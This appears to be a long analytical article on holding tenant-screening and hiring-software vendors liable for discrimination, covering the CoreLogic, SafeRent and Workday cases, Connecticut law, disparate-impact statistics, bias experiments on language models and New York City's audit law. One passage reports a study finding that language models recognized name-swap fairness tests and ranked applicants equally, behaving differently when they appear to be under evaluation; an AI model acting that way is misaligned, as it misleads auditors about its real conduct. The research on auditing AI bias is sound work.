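Private plaintiffs who take up the cases that federal agencies have dropped must first decide whom to sue. The landlord or employer is the obvious defendant because it made the decision, but it may be one of thousands of customers, and a judgment against it leaves the vendor free to sell the same tool to the rest. A Connecticut family spent almost eight years trying to hold a vendor liable in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026). They lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on February 20, 2026, five days before Tong issued his memorandum.

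### The Arroyos' application

Carmen Arroyo lived in a one-bedroom apartment at ArtSpace, a building in Windham, Connecticut. In July 2015 her son Mikhail had an accident that injured his brain and left him unable to walk or talk. A court appointed her as one of his conservators, with legal authority to act for him. By April 2016 he was ready to leave his nursing home, and she asked to move to a two-bedroom apartment where she could care for him.

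WinnResidential, which managed the building, checked Mikhail's background with CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut described how CrimSAFE worked, based on the trial record, in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2023). CoreLogic held more than half a billion criminal records, sorted into 36 kinds of offense. For each kind, the landlord chose how many years back to look, up to 99 for convictions and seven for mere charges. CrimSAFE then searched for records matching the applicant and reported any that fell within those settings.

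On April 26, 2016, the on-site manager entered Mikhail's details. The report came back almost instantly with the words "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and then follow the building's policies. The manager couldn't verify this because WinnResidential had chosen to hide the details from on-site staff. She told Arroyo that Mikhail had been turned down and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

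The record was a pending retail theft charge in Pennsylvania from before the accident, with no conviction. Three weeks earlier, HUD had issued its guidance on criminal records, since withdrawn, warning that landlords could not justify excluding people because of arrests alone. CoreLogic had emailed its customers about the guidance and advised them to consult their lawyers.

CoreLogic would not release Mikhail's file to Arroyo without a power of attorney, which he was legally unable to give. In November it agreed to accept her conservatorship certificate instead, but only with a visible court seal, and the copies she sent did not show one. She didn't find out about the charge until December, when WinnResidential told her. Pennsylvania withdrew the charge in April 2017 after she sent the court his medical history.

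By then she had filed a complaint against WinnResidential with the CHRO, which held a hearing on June 13, 2017. Ten days later WinnResidential accepted Mikhail, almost 14 months after refusing him. In August it settled for $50,000 and promised to train its staff in fair housing law.

### The rulings of 2020 and 2023

In April 2018 Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit that had helped her, sued CoreLogic in federal court, and their claims had different outcomes.

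| Claim against CoreLogic | 2020 | 2023, after trial | 2026, on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, brought by Arroyo | Went to trial | Failed | Failed on the merits |
| The same claim, brought by the center | Went to trial | Failed | Dismissed for lack of standing |
| Disability discrimination under the Fair Housing Act | Failed | No longer in the case | Failed on the merits |
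| Withholding Mikhail's file, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act | Went to trial in part | Succeeded; $4,000 award | Reversed |
| Unfair trade practices under CUTPA | Went to trial | Failed or abandoned | Not appealed |

In August 2020, Judge Vanessa Bryant of the District of Connecticut narrowed *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2020). She sent the race claims to trial, partly because the parties disputed whether landlords could see the full criminal records. The plaintiffs argued that landlords could not, and that CrimSAFE therefore prevented them from considering each applicant individually, according to *Judge Advances Fair Housing Case Citing Racial Implications of Criminal Record Screening* (2020), by the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein.

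The trial evidence undercut that argument. Full access was the default, and WinnResidential had switched it off for its leasing staff. One executive explained that the company feared commissions would influence agents' decisions. Bryant found that the landlord decided which records counted, who saw them, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept the applicant. Because CoreLogic had only a "tenuous" connection to the refusal, she concluded that it had not denied anyone housing.

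Other evidence suggested that CrimSAFE made the decisions itself. In 2015 CoreLogic told prospective customers that CrimSAFE delivered "an accept/decline leasing decision" to their staff. On an older form, landlords entered the number of years that would cause a "decline". As late as 2019, a CoreLogic summary for WinnResidential listed settings that the company might increase if it had problems with crime. A regional manager at WinnResidential testified that he thought CrimSAFE decided who qualified. The district court found him unreliable because he remembered little. It gave more weight to CoreLogic's newer marketing and training, in which CoreLogic told landlords to apply their own policies.

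CoreLogic could also show that the filter helped some applicants. Its unfiltered product reported criminal records for 14% of a group of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported them for only 6% of the same group because landlords had set it to ignore old or minor offenses.

Arroyo won on the credit-reporting claim. Bryant held that CoreLogic had willfully broken the law between June and November 2016 by demanding a document that Mikhail could not legally provide. She awarded $1,000 in statutory damages, $3,000 in punitive damages, and attorneys' fees. The CUTPA claim about CrimSAFE failed because it depended on the same finding that CoreLogic had made housing unavailable. The plaintiffs had abandoned their CUTPA claim about the file.

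### Why the Second Circuit ruled for the vendor

The appeals court ruled that the center lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether CrimSAFE discriminated. Standing in federal court requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused. The center said it had diverted money and staff to investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and revising its training. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court had held that an organization cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose what someone else does. The Second Circuit saw no difference between the two cases. The center had tried to withdraw its claim five months after oral argument, but the judges refused.

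The ruling also makes it harder for fair housing groups to sue in their own name in the federal courts of Connecticut, New York and Vermont. This may weaken enforcement more than the part about vendors, because these groups can compare what happens to many applicants, while a rejected tenant usually knows only about their own application.

Arroyo had standing, so the court had to decide whether CoreLogic was liable to her. It first corrected Bryant, who had asked whether the Fair Housing Act applied to CoreLogic at all. The act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one because of race or national origin, and it exempts no type of defendant. Banks, cities, real estate agents and screening companies can all violate it.

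But Arroyo also had to prove that CoreLogic's conduct led directly to the refusal, a requirement called proximate cause. Foreseeable harm is not enough. The Supreme Court has limited liability under the act to harm at the first step after the defendant's conduct, and the Second Circuit counted several steps here. CoreLogic supplied a tool, and WinnResidential chose the settings, hid the details from its staff, and then turned Mikhail down.

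Arroyo replied that CoreLogic could have left arrests and old records out of its reports. The court answered that federal law permits a company to report charges less than seven years old, and that a duty to withhold them would extend liability well past the first step. Arroyo also relied on the cat's paw theory, under which an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor manipulates a manager into firing someone. The judges thought the theory did not fit, because CoreLogic gave WinnResidential accurate information of the kind it had asked for and never told it to reject anyone.

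The remaining claims failed on narrower grounds. CoreLogic had never received another request from a conservator, so Arroyo could not show that its rules on releasing files harmed disabled people as a group. The court reversed the credit-reporting award because CoreLogic's unlawful demand for a power of attorney was not what kept the file from her. She had not sent a certificate with a visible seal, even after CoreLogic told her to.

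The Second Circuit did not decide whether WinnResidential's policy disproportionately harmed Hispanic applicants or whether a landlord could justify it, and it did not hold that screening companies are safe from fair housing suits. Appeals courts treat proximate cause as a question of fact and defer to the trial judge unless the finding is clearly wrong. If another judge heard different evidence and found that a vendor's tool had effectively made the decision, the same court might uphold that finding too.

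The two companies' accounts show how a landlord and its vendor can each deny responsibility for a decision. WinnResidential told the CHRO that it did not know the facts behind the criminal record but trusted the results it was given. CoreLogic told the federal court that the decision was WinnResidential's. The family got compensation only because WinnResidential could not argue, as CoreLogic had, that the decision was another company's.

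### Louis v. SafeRent

A Massachusetts case involved the same business, renamed SafeRent Solutions, and a different product, the SafeRent Score. The score is a single number, based partly on credit history, that is supposed to predict how well someone will perform as a tenant.

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment near Boston in 2021. She had more than 16 years of good references from her previous landlord. The management company turned her down because of her tenant-screening score, and when she objected, it told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

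Louis and another applicant, Monica Douglas, brought a class action in 2022. They alleged that SafeRent's score gave too much weight to debts unrelated to rent and ignored the voucher, which pays most of the rent directly to the landlord. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average, so the plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's score had a disparate impact on them. They argued that SafeRent was liable because it had designed the score and landlords relied on it to reject people.

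Like CoreLogic, SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. In July 2023, six days after Bryant ruled for CoreLogic, Judge Angel Kelley refused to dismiss the main discrimination claims against SafeRent. But Kelley had to assume that the allegations were true, while Bryant ruled after hearing ten days of evidence. SafeRent might still have won at trial by showing that landlords often ignored its scores.

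The parties settled before that question was resolved, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. For five years, it must also restrict its use of scores for applicants with vouchers and have an outside body validate any new score it develops for them. These terms affect every landlord that buys the product, which a settlement with a single landlord could not do.

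### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. He sued Workday in California in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He argues that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software, and federal employment law defines an employer to include its agents. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) points out that he does not claim Workday was his employer.

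In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on this theory. She reasoned that if employers hand the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's software, Workday is doing work that employers have traditionally done themselves. One of Mobley's rejections had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. Lin dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

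The court ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). If neither the employer nor the vendor made the decision, an applicant might have nobody to sue. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted.

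In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. She provisionally found that they were subject to the same policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen them (Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action*). More than 15,000 people joined.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, against disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, HR Dive reports, but neither covers California. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In June she ruled that California's own discrimination law could apply because Workday has its headquarters there, and in July she refused to let the company appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

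The plaintiffs have had setbacks too. Law360 also reports that attorney-client privilege shields Workday's bias-testing data from them, although it might be the best evidence of how the tools treat different groups. In January Lin had questioned whether their lawyers were up to the job, saying they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel".

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject a wider class covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says each employer turns on and configures the AI features, and that for most of the people who joined the group, there is no evidence the features scored them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

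Workday also compares the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features with nearly 500 that had not. Plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both groups. This is weak evidence for Workday, because most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence. A feature could lower an older applicant's chances from 10% to 5%, and the typical outcome would still be the same. Workday has a stronger argument that someone whose application was never scored has no claim about the score.

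Mobley's case has not settled, and it has gone further than Louis's did but not as far as Arroyo's. Judge Lin has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether the company actually acted as anyone's agent.

### A filter and a score

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they involved different tools. CrimSAFE was essentially a filter. If a landlord wanted to exclude people charged with theft in the past seven years, it set the period to seven years, and the software found those people. The landlord chose the policy and could have checked it on the settings page.

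When a tool produces its own score, by contrast, the vendor chooses the data, decides how much each item counts and often suggests a cutoff, while the landlord sees a number. If the score counts eviction cases that tenants won, the landlord may not know this and may have no setting to change it.

That difference bears on causation. The Second Circuit stressed that the screening policies "did not originate with CoreLogic". A court could not say that of a score whose formula the vendor wrote. In 2024, Lin similarly distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision. She might well have ruled for CoreLogic on Bryant's findings, and the Second Circuit might have let a case like Louis's go to trial.

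A vendor that sells scores could still argue that the landlord made the final decision, since the landlord set the cutoff and could have accepted anyone below it. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on how often landlords actually accept such applicants. If a vendor's customers reject 499 of every 500 applicants below the suggested cutoff, their power to make exceptions is close to a formality, but if they accept a third, the vendor has a good defense. Vendors may already have this information. CrimSAFE, for example, let landlords record that they had accepted someone despite a criminal record.

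With many products, the vendor and the customer each make some of the choices. Even CrimSAFE contained choices CoreLogic had made, such as which offenses belonged together and how closely a name had to match. If CrimSAFE had attached another man's theft charge to Mikhail, the mistake would have been CoreLogic's. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with the employer's job posting, so the employer supplies the requirements but Workday's software determines what counts as a match.

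A vendor can also relabel a tool's results without changing what the tool does. CoreLogic's older forms used "decline" where its later reports used "Record(s) Found", and the later wording helped it win. If courts rely heavily on labels and disclaimers, vendors will add more of them, and leasing agents will probably keep treating the result as a rejection.

### Whether a Connecticut court could go further

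The Second Circuit interpreted federal law. A Connecticut judge interpreting a state statute must follow the Connecticut Supreme Court, which treats federal rulings on similar laws as guidance it may depart from. In *Patino v. Birken Manufacturing* (2012), for instance, the court held that state law protected a gay worker from a hostile work environment at a time when federal courts generally did not read federal law that way.

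Section 46a-64c of the General Statutes bans housing discrimination, including discrimination based on a tenant's lawful source of income, so a voucher holder like Louis could claim that the voucher itself lowered a screening score. Tenants can also sue directly in Superior Court within a year under section 46a-98a, without the CHRO release that job applicants need.

The state statute, section 46a-64c, helps less on the question of who is liable. It uses the same words as the federal act, to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home, and a vendor would urge the court to read them the same way. It also has no general ban on aiding someone else's discrimination. Section 46a-58 is broader and applies to any person who subjects someone, or causes someone to be subjected, to a loss of legal rights because of race or certain other characteristics. But a tenant who relied on it would still have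 to argue about what caused the refusal.

Employment law gives applicants a better way to hold a vendor liable. Section 46a-60 forbids "any person, whether an employer or an employee or not" from aiding, abetting, inciting, compelling or coercing a discriminatory employment practice. A software company is legally a person. An applicant using this provision would have to prove that the employer discriminated and Workday helped, but not that Workday made the decision.

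*Evening Sentinel v. National Organization for Women* (1975) is a precedent for holding an intermediary responsible. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled against newspapers that sorted help-wanted advertisements into columns for men and women. The newspapers did not hire anyone through those advertisements, but they arranged the information that employers and job seekers used, which is roughly what a ranking tool does.

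Unlike a newspaper that heads a column "Male", a vendor may not know that its model ranks women lower. Aiding or abetting usually implies some knowledge of what the other person is doing, and it's unclear how that would apply in a disparate-impact case, where even the employer may not have meant to discriminate. A vendor that had seen a bad test result or received complaints would be in a much weaker position than one that had not. No Connecticut appellate court is known to have applied the provision to a software vendor.

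Mobley's agency theory might not apply in Connecticut. Section 46a-60 does ban discrimination by an employer or "the employer's agent", but in *Perodeau v. Hartford* (2002) the state Supreme Court held that this language does not make individual employees personally liable. A vendor could argue that it makes only the employer liable for what its agents do. The CART Act's rule that AI is no defense does not settle whether the vendor is liable, because a vendor's defense is that somebody else made the decision.

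A Connecticut court could therefore hold a vendor liable where the Second Circuit did not, and is more likely to do so in a hiring case than in a housing case. A housing plaintiff would have the best chance against a vendor that produces its own score and whose customers almost always follow it. The vendor of a product like CrimSAFE would probably avoid liability under state law too.

Tong could bring such a case himself. The federal standing rule that defeated the Connecticut Fair Housing Center does not bind state courts, and a vendor that scores applicants for many landlords is a natural target for a pattern suit under section 3-129g. He would still have to prove that the vendor's conduct led to the refusals, but unlike Arroyo, he could subpoena the vendor's records before filing suit.

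### Whom one rejected tenant could sue

The woman in Hartford whose score counted an eviction case she had won could sue the landlord, the screening company, or both. Suppose she is Black, the company calculated the score, and the landlord chose the cutoff.

| Defendant | Law | Her claim | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Fair Housing Act; section 46a-64c | The cutoff excludes far more Black applicants than white ones without a good reason | The score predicts unpaid rent, and the business needs it |
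| Screening company | Fair Housing Act | Its score made the apartment unavailable to her | The landlord set the cutoff and rejected her |
| Screening company | Section 46a-64c | State law should reach a company whose formula caused the refusal | The state law has the same wording as the federal one |
| Screening company | Fair Credit Reporting Act | It reported the eviction case without saying that she won | It used reasonable procedures, and the case did exist |
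| Screening company | CUTPA | It sold an unfair or deceptive product that cost her money | The landlord's decision caused any loss |

Her discrimination claim is strongest against the landlord, because nobody can dispute that it turned her down. She must first show that the cutoff has a discriminatory effect. The landlord can then defend the cutoff as necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as getting the rent paid. If that defense succeeds, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to achieve the same purpose. An obvious candidate is the same score without the cases that tenants won. The landlord might reply that the vendor doesn't offer such a score, but it could buy a different product.

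She should probably begin her case against the screening company with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A claim under the act concerns how the company handled her file, so the company cannot blame the landlord for the mistake. The act requires reasonable procedures to ensure the greatest possible accuracy, and a file that shows an eviction case but leaves out the result could mislead anyone who reads it. In October 2023, TransUnion agreed to pay $15 million after federal regulators accused its tenant-screening business of, among other things, reporting the outcomes of eviction cases inaccurately.

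The same act requires the landlord to give the applicant a notice that names the company that supplied the report and explains that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. Because of a mistake in her paperwork, Arroyo lost the only claim she had won. Her experience suggests that the applicant should ask for the file immediately, send exactly the identification the company requests, and keep copies.

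A landlord that settles, as WinnResidential did, may want the screening company to share the cost, but whether it can may depend on their contract. WinnResidential's agreement with CoreLogic made the landlord solely responsible for using the reports lawfully.

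## How discrimination by an algorithm can be detected and proved

The woman in Hartford cannot prove disparate impact from her own file alone. She has to show how the same score and cutoff affected the other applicants, and only the landlord and the screening company have those records. Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact, so she or Tong would have to obtain the records.

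### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

In her claim against the landlord, she would first show a disparity. The landlord would then justify it, and she could still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. Title VII sets out similar steps for employment. The applicant must tie the disparity to a particular practice, and the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An alternative counts only if it would serve the employer's purpose and the employer refuses to adopt it.

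An opaque model is mainly a problem for whichever side has the burden of proof. The applicant has that burden at the first step, and she may not know whether the score, the cutoff or the leasing agent caused her rejection. In employment cases, Title VII makes some allowance for this: it allows a court to treat an employer's whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be analyzed separately.

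An employer also can't excuse a biased test by pointing to balanced final results. Connecticut tried this defense and lost in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state required candidates for supervisor jobs to pass a written exam. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. The US Supreme Court held that this was no defense against claims by people who had failed the exam. Software can screen out applicants at an early stage, as that exam did.

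Software can also make the first step easier, because it often logs every score and the date of each decision. An investigator can use the log to count who passed. With access to the software, the investigator can also change one item in a file, rerun the software and see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a recruiter.

This repeatability has limits. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that a language model may give varying answers even at its most predictable setting, so a test may have to repeat each question. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), for example, describes an experiment that submitted each of 216 versions of a startup founder's profile 25 times. The paper's main concern is that audits expire when a company serves the model from its own computers, because the company can replace the model after the audit. An investigator therefore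 needs the version that made the disputed decision.

At the second step, the burden of proof moves to the landlord or employer. A landlord who can't explain what goes into a score will struggle to show that the score is necessary. The log may help by showing whether accepted tenants with low scores paid their rent less reliably, but it can't show whether rejected applicants would have paid. A landlord who never accepts anyone below 600 has no payment records for tenants who score 580, though a vendor whose customers use different cutoffs may have some.

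The applicant has the burden again at the third step, where being able to rerun the algorithm helps her most. An expert could remove the eviction cases that tenants won, score the same applicants again and compare the results. If the gap shrinks and the new score predicts unpaid rent just as well, she has shown a less discriminatory alternative. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut had a simple comparison of this kind in the CoreLogic case, involving two products and one pool of applicants. Getting access to the model is difficult because the vendor will probably call it a trade secret, and the expert's work could cost far more than one tenant's claim is worth.

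### A worked example

Suppose a screening tool passes 300 of 600 applicants from one group (50%) and 140 of 400 from another (35%). The ratio of the second pass rate to the first is 0.70. Federal agencies have long used a four-fifths guideline in employment, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of a disparate impact. The guideline is only a rule of thumb and does not account for differences that arise by chance.

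A significance test does. Overall, the tool passed 440 of 1,000 people, or 44%. If it really treated the groups alike, chance would still produce some gap between them, and the standard error measures the typical size of that gap:

√(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

The actual gap is 15 points, about 4.7 times as large. The second column below shows the same pass rates with a tenth as many applicants.

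| | 1,000 applicants | 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 300 of 600 pass (50%) | 30 of 60 pass (50%) |
| Second group | 140 of 400 pass (35%) | 14 of 40 pass (35%) |
| Ratio of pass rates | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.2 points | 10.1 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Probability of a gap at least this large by chance | About 3 in a million | About 1 in 7 |

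In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger business is well past that threshold, but the smaller one falls short of it, even though its tool disadvantages the second group just as much. At these pass rates, a business would need about 175 applicants to reach two standard deviations. If the gap were only five percentage points, it would need about 1,600.

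A landlord with ten apartments may not see 175 applicants in a decade. A survey in TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) found AI screening most common among landlords who own fewer units and those who serve lower-income renters. Discrimination may therefore be hardest to detect statistically among the landlords most likely to use AI screening.

Large samples can mislead too, because they can make a small gap statistically significant. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit considered a written exam that Black candidates passed at 87% of the white rate. The gap was 2.68 standard deviations, but the court found it too small to matter. The four-fifths guideline can also miss a serious disparity when most people pass. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase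 loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Black applicants were almost three times as likely to be denied. But if everyone who wasn't denied counts as having passed, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.89, well above the guideline's threshold of 0.8.

One way around the small-sample problem is to combine applicants from several landlords who use the same score and cutoff. The combined figures could be misleading if the landlords differ, for example if Black applicants apply mostly to buildings where few people of any race get in. The investigator therefore has to compare applicants of different races within each building before adding up the results.

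An investigator could also apply the landlord's cutoff to a larger group of similar renters. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted national height and weight figures as evidence that Alabama's minimums for prison guards excluded far more women than men. A fixed cutoff on a score resembles a minimum height. The landlord would reply that its applicants differ from the larger group, which will sometimes be true.

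*A Home for Digital Equity*, an article in the California Law Review, proposes relying more on another kind of fair housing claim, that a practice creates or perpetuates segregation. Such a claim can concern a single decision and needs narrower statistics, focused on geography. It may work well against a vendor that screens tenants across a whole city, but one small landlord's rejections will seldom change a neighborhood's makeup enough to measure.

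### Experiments with matched files

Investigators can test for discrimination without applicant records by running an experiment. Fair housing groups have long sent the same agent pairs of testers who are alike in background and needs but differ in race, according to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026). Researchers do the same with written applications. In one US experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, distinctively Black names lowered employers' response rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

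Researchers now run such tests on general-purpose language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked models whether to call an applicant, while Keita and colleagues asked them to estimate a salary. In lending, Agarwal and colleagues presented the same mortgage application in two neighborhoods. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, stated the borrower's race or hinted at it through a name or location. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on job, loan and emergency-room files.

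| Experiment | Files | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 matched pairs of job applicants | 14, released from 2023 to 2026 | The 2023 model favored white names by 2.1 points; later ones showed no significant gap or favored Black names by up to 3 points |
| Keita and colleagues | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | 5, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | Salary estimates 1% to 2.8% higher for men; less consistent differences by race |
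| Vohra and Ravikiran | 12 files in each field, under 40 names | 5, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | No significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 8,373 mortgage applications in 2 versions each | 4 small open models | Three denied applications from minority neighborhoods more often, by up to 20.6 points |
| Bowen and colleagues | Altered versions of real mortgage applications | Several generations | More denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants |

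These results don't agree, even for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favored Black applicants more than any other model in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage test, it had the largest gap in the other direction, denying 55% of applications when they came from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York and 34% when the same applications came from white ones. The results on sex also conflict. Most of the newer models in the hiring test favored women for a call, while all five models in the salary test put a higher value on men.

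This is partly because the researchers changed different things. Agarwal and colleagues told the models what percentage of each neighborhood's residents belonged to minorities, which a careful lender would leave out. They also used only applications that real lenders had turned down, so their results may not hold for stronger borrowers. Keita and colleagues gave the female résumés words such as "empathetic" and the male ones words such as "decisive". Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the salary gap, and the adjectives and similar phrases accounted for the rest.

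A test's design can also affect its results. Vohra and Ravikiran found that when the applicants' files differed only by name, the models usually recognized a fairness test and ranked everyone equally. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications, the first person on the list gained about as much as any racial group did. Their finding of no bias is strongest for hiring. In the lending rankings, they could not rule out a penalty as large as one an earlier study found in charitable aid decisions.

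The wording of an employer's job advertisement can also affect how a model treats candidates of different races. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favored nonwhite candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language and penalized them when it stressed cultural fit. The same model could therefore favor nonwhite candidates at one employer and penalize them at another.

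The studies also disagree about whether simply instructing a model to be unbiased works, which matters for the third step of a lawsuit, where the plaintiff can propose an alternative. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, another version of the Bowen study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2025) report that telling the model to make unbiased decisions closed the approval gap and narrowed the gap in interest rates. But Agarwal and colleagues found that such instructions did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. Keita and colleagues recount a 2025 study of hiring in which Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions failed once the prompt included realistic detail, with a bias of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates. An expert would therefore have to test the instructions on the actual tool.

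Researchers have studied rental applications less. In David Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, described in the institute's *How Fair Are AI Decisions About People?* (2026), models chose between two people in situations that included evictions. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* examines whether models steer people toward particular neighborhoods. Neither tests how a model screens tenants, and there is no known large experiment with matched rental applications.

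Even a perfect experiment that changes applicants' names tests only for disparate treatment. A screening score that never uses names would pass, yet it could still reject far more Black applicants because it counts eviction filings. A vendor that advertises a clean name test has not shown that its product is free of disparate impact. A tool can also fail the name test without causing a large enough disparity for a disparate-impact case. If it passes 50% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants in a large experiment, the ratio is 0.94, and the gap may be real but too small for such a case.

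### What New York City's audit law revealed

The experiments used models that an employer or lender might buy, but researchers wrote the prompts. The best public evidence about tools in use comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares groups by sex and race, using either their pass rates or the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups, so an employer can publish results that show a large disparity and keep using the tool.

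For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries because the city kept no public collection. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. The city's rules don't cover all of that software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human conclusion. The employer decides whether its own tool meets this test, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

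In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.80, but each audit compares many groups, some of them small, so the lowest ratio will often be low by chance. An earlier search that Gerchick and colleagues cite found 96% of individual ratios above 0.80. None of the low ratios in the newer study came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a nonwhite group passed at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

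The audits may also have missed disparities, because in 83% of them the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes of most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that up to 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. Under the milder assumption that these people resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of the true disparity, but they show that a ratio above 0.80 proves little when the race or sex of many applicants is unknown.

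Employers may also rely on an audit that combines data from many companies, and readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have posted results from the same analyses of tools sold by HireVue. When real data were lacking, the law allowed test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show whether the tool is biased.

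Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and called its enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but when the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

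The comptroller's findings are about compliance with the audit rules, not proof that 17 companies discriminated, and they show that New York's form of disclosure was weak. The law revealed disparities that outsiders could not have seen before, but it seldom showed which employers' applicants were affected, and it did not require employers to justify the disparities. A law that required audits of each employer's own data, published in one public database, might work much better.

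New York's audits could also make the CART Act's hiring notices more useful. A rejected applicant in Connecticut could take the tool's trade name from the notice and look for a New York audit of the same product. A low ratio in that audit could give Tong a reason to investigate, though it would not prove anything about the Connecticut employer.

### Whether the attorney general can find what victims cannot

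Supporters of AI-specific laws argue that people cannot complain about discrimination they don't know about, but Tong's office relies partly on complaints. In the press release for the memorandum, the office invites people "who believe they have been harmed" by unlawful AI to file a complaint on the Connecticut Attorney General's website. A rejected renter has little reason to believe this happened to her, even if she receives a credit-reporting notice.

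Once the attorney general starts investigating, he can get much more evidence than she can. Under section 3-129g he can subpoena a vendor's records for every landlord it serves, which would provide the missing comparison and larger samples. But his subpoena power follows the Connecticut Antitrust Act, which requires reason to believe that someone has broken the law, so it is much better for proving discrimination than for discovering it. He also has limited time to act, because the section does not let him bring a claim after the legal deadline, according to the text published by the Connecticut General Assembly.

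The attorney general doesn't have to wait for a victim to come forward. His staff could send matched applications to landlords, study New York's audits or interview a vendor's former employees. Any of these might justify a subpoena. The claim that victims cannot know they were discriminated against is therefore a good argument for notices and routine testing, but it doesn't show that existing law is unenforceable. Enforcement depends largely on how many investigations the office can afford.

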